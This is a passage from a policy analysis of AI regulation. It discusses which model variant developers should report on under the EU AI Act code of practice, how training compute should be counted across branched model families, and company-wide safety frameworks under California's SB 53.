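The best variant is a good choice for risks that depend on peak ability. Someone trying to design a biological weapon would presumably look for the most capable model available. If that model can't help, a weaker variant with the same safeguards probably can't either.

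For harms that depend on scale, the most widely used variant may matter more than the best one. Suppose the best variant has 1 million users and a cheaper one has 100 million. If the cheaper one is half as likely to help a given user commit fraud, it would still help in 50 times as many cases. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach, and the code of practice lists the number of users, how a model is released and how easily its safeguards can be removed as possible sources of risk. The Forum recognises that wide deployment can make a variant worth reporting on, but leaves that decision to the developer.

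"Best" is also ambiguous. The Forum would let developers identify the best variant using public benchmarks, private benchmarks or their own overall judgement. The variant that is best at mathematics may not be the best at virology, and a developer could choose a measure that favours the variant with the best safety results.

Timing is another problem, because nobody knows which variant will be the best of a six-month period until the period ends. If the report is due then, people may already have been using the model for months. If it is due before release, the developer has to report each variant that beats all the earlier ones, which would be most of them if the variants improve steadily.

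The code of practice handles this better. It also uses a six-month schedule for the most capable models, but any systemic-risk model needs a new assessment if a change undermines the case that it is safe. A regulator could go slightly further and ask for a one-page notice for every other variant, stating its added compute, approximate number of users, release method and any changes to its safeguards. The regulator could then request a full report on a weaker variant that had far more users or whose weights anyone could download.

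### Regulating families of models or their developers

A law could avoid many arguments about versions by regulating a whole family of models, meaning everything a developer builds from one pre-training run. The developer would keep one record of training compute and one risk file for the family, and update both with each release. The Commission's broad definition of a model already comes close to this approach.

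Counting compute by model family, however, requires a rule for branches. Suppose the company trains its original model of 7 × 10^24 FLOP further to make two separate versions, using another 2 × 10^24 for a coding model and 2 × 10^24 for a chat model. Training the whole family took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but each version accounts for only 9 × 10^24, including the original model's training.

The guidelines could support either figure. They treat both branches as part of one model, which suggests adding all the compute together. But they also require counting the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and training the chat version did not add to the coding version's capabilities. Using the largest total behind any single version makes more sense for a capability threshold. If the company later merged the two branches, the merged model's total would be 1.1 × 10^25.

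Some duties already apply to a developer as a whole. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes SB 53's "enterprise-wide" framework, in which a company explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and manages its own use of frontier models. Only developers above the revenue threshold must publish one. Signatories of the EU code likewise write a general safety framework and review it at least every twelve months.

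A company-wide document works well for security, staffing and procedures, which don't change with every update. It can also cover models that the company never releases. But it can't show whether a model's October update is better than its May version at finding software vulnerabilities, so someone still has to test individual models.

Regulating developers rather than individual models doesn't remove the need to count compute. In both California and the EU, a developer's duties normally depend on the compute used to build a particular model. A company-wide rule could use revenue or total AI spending instead, but it would cover large firms whose models are far from the frontier and might miss a small laboratory that built a very capable model on another developer's weights.
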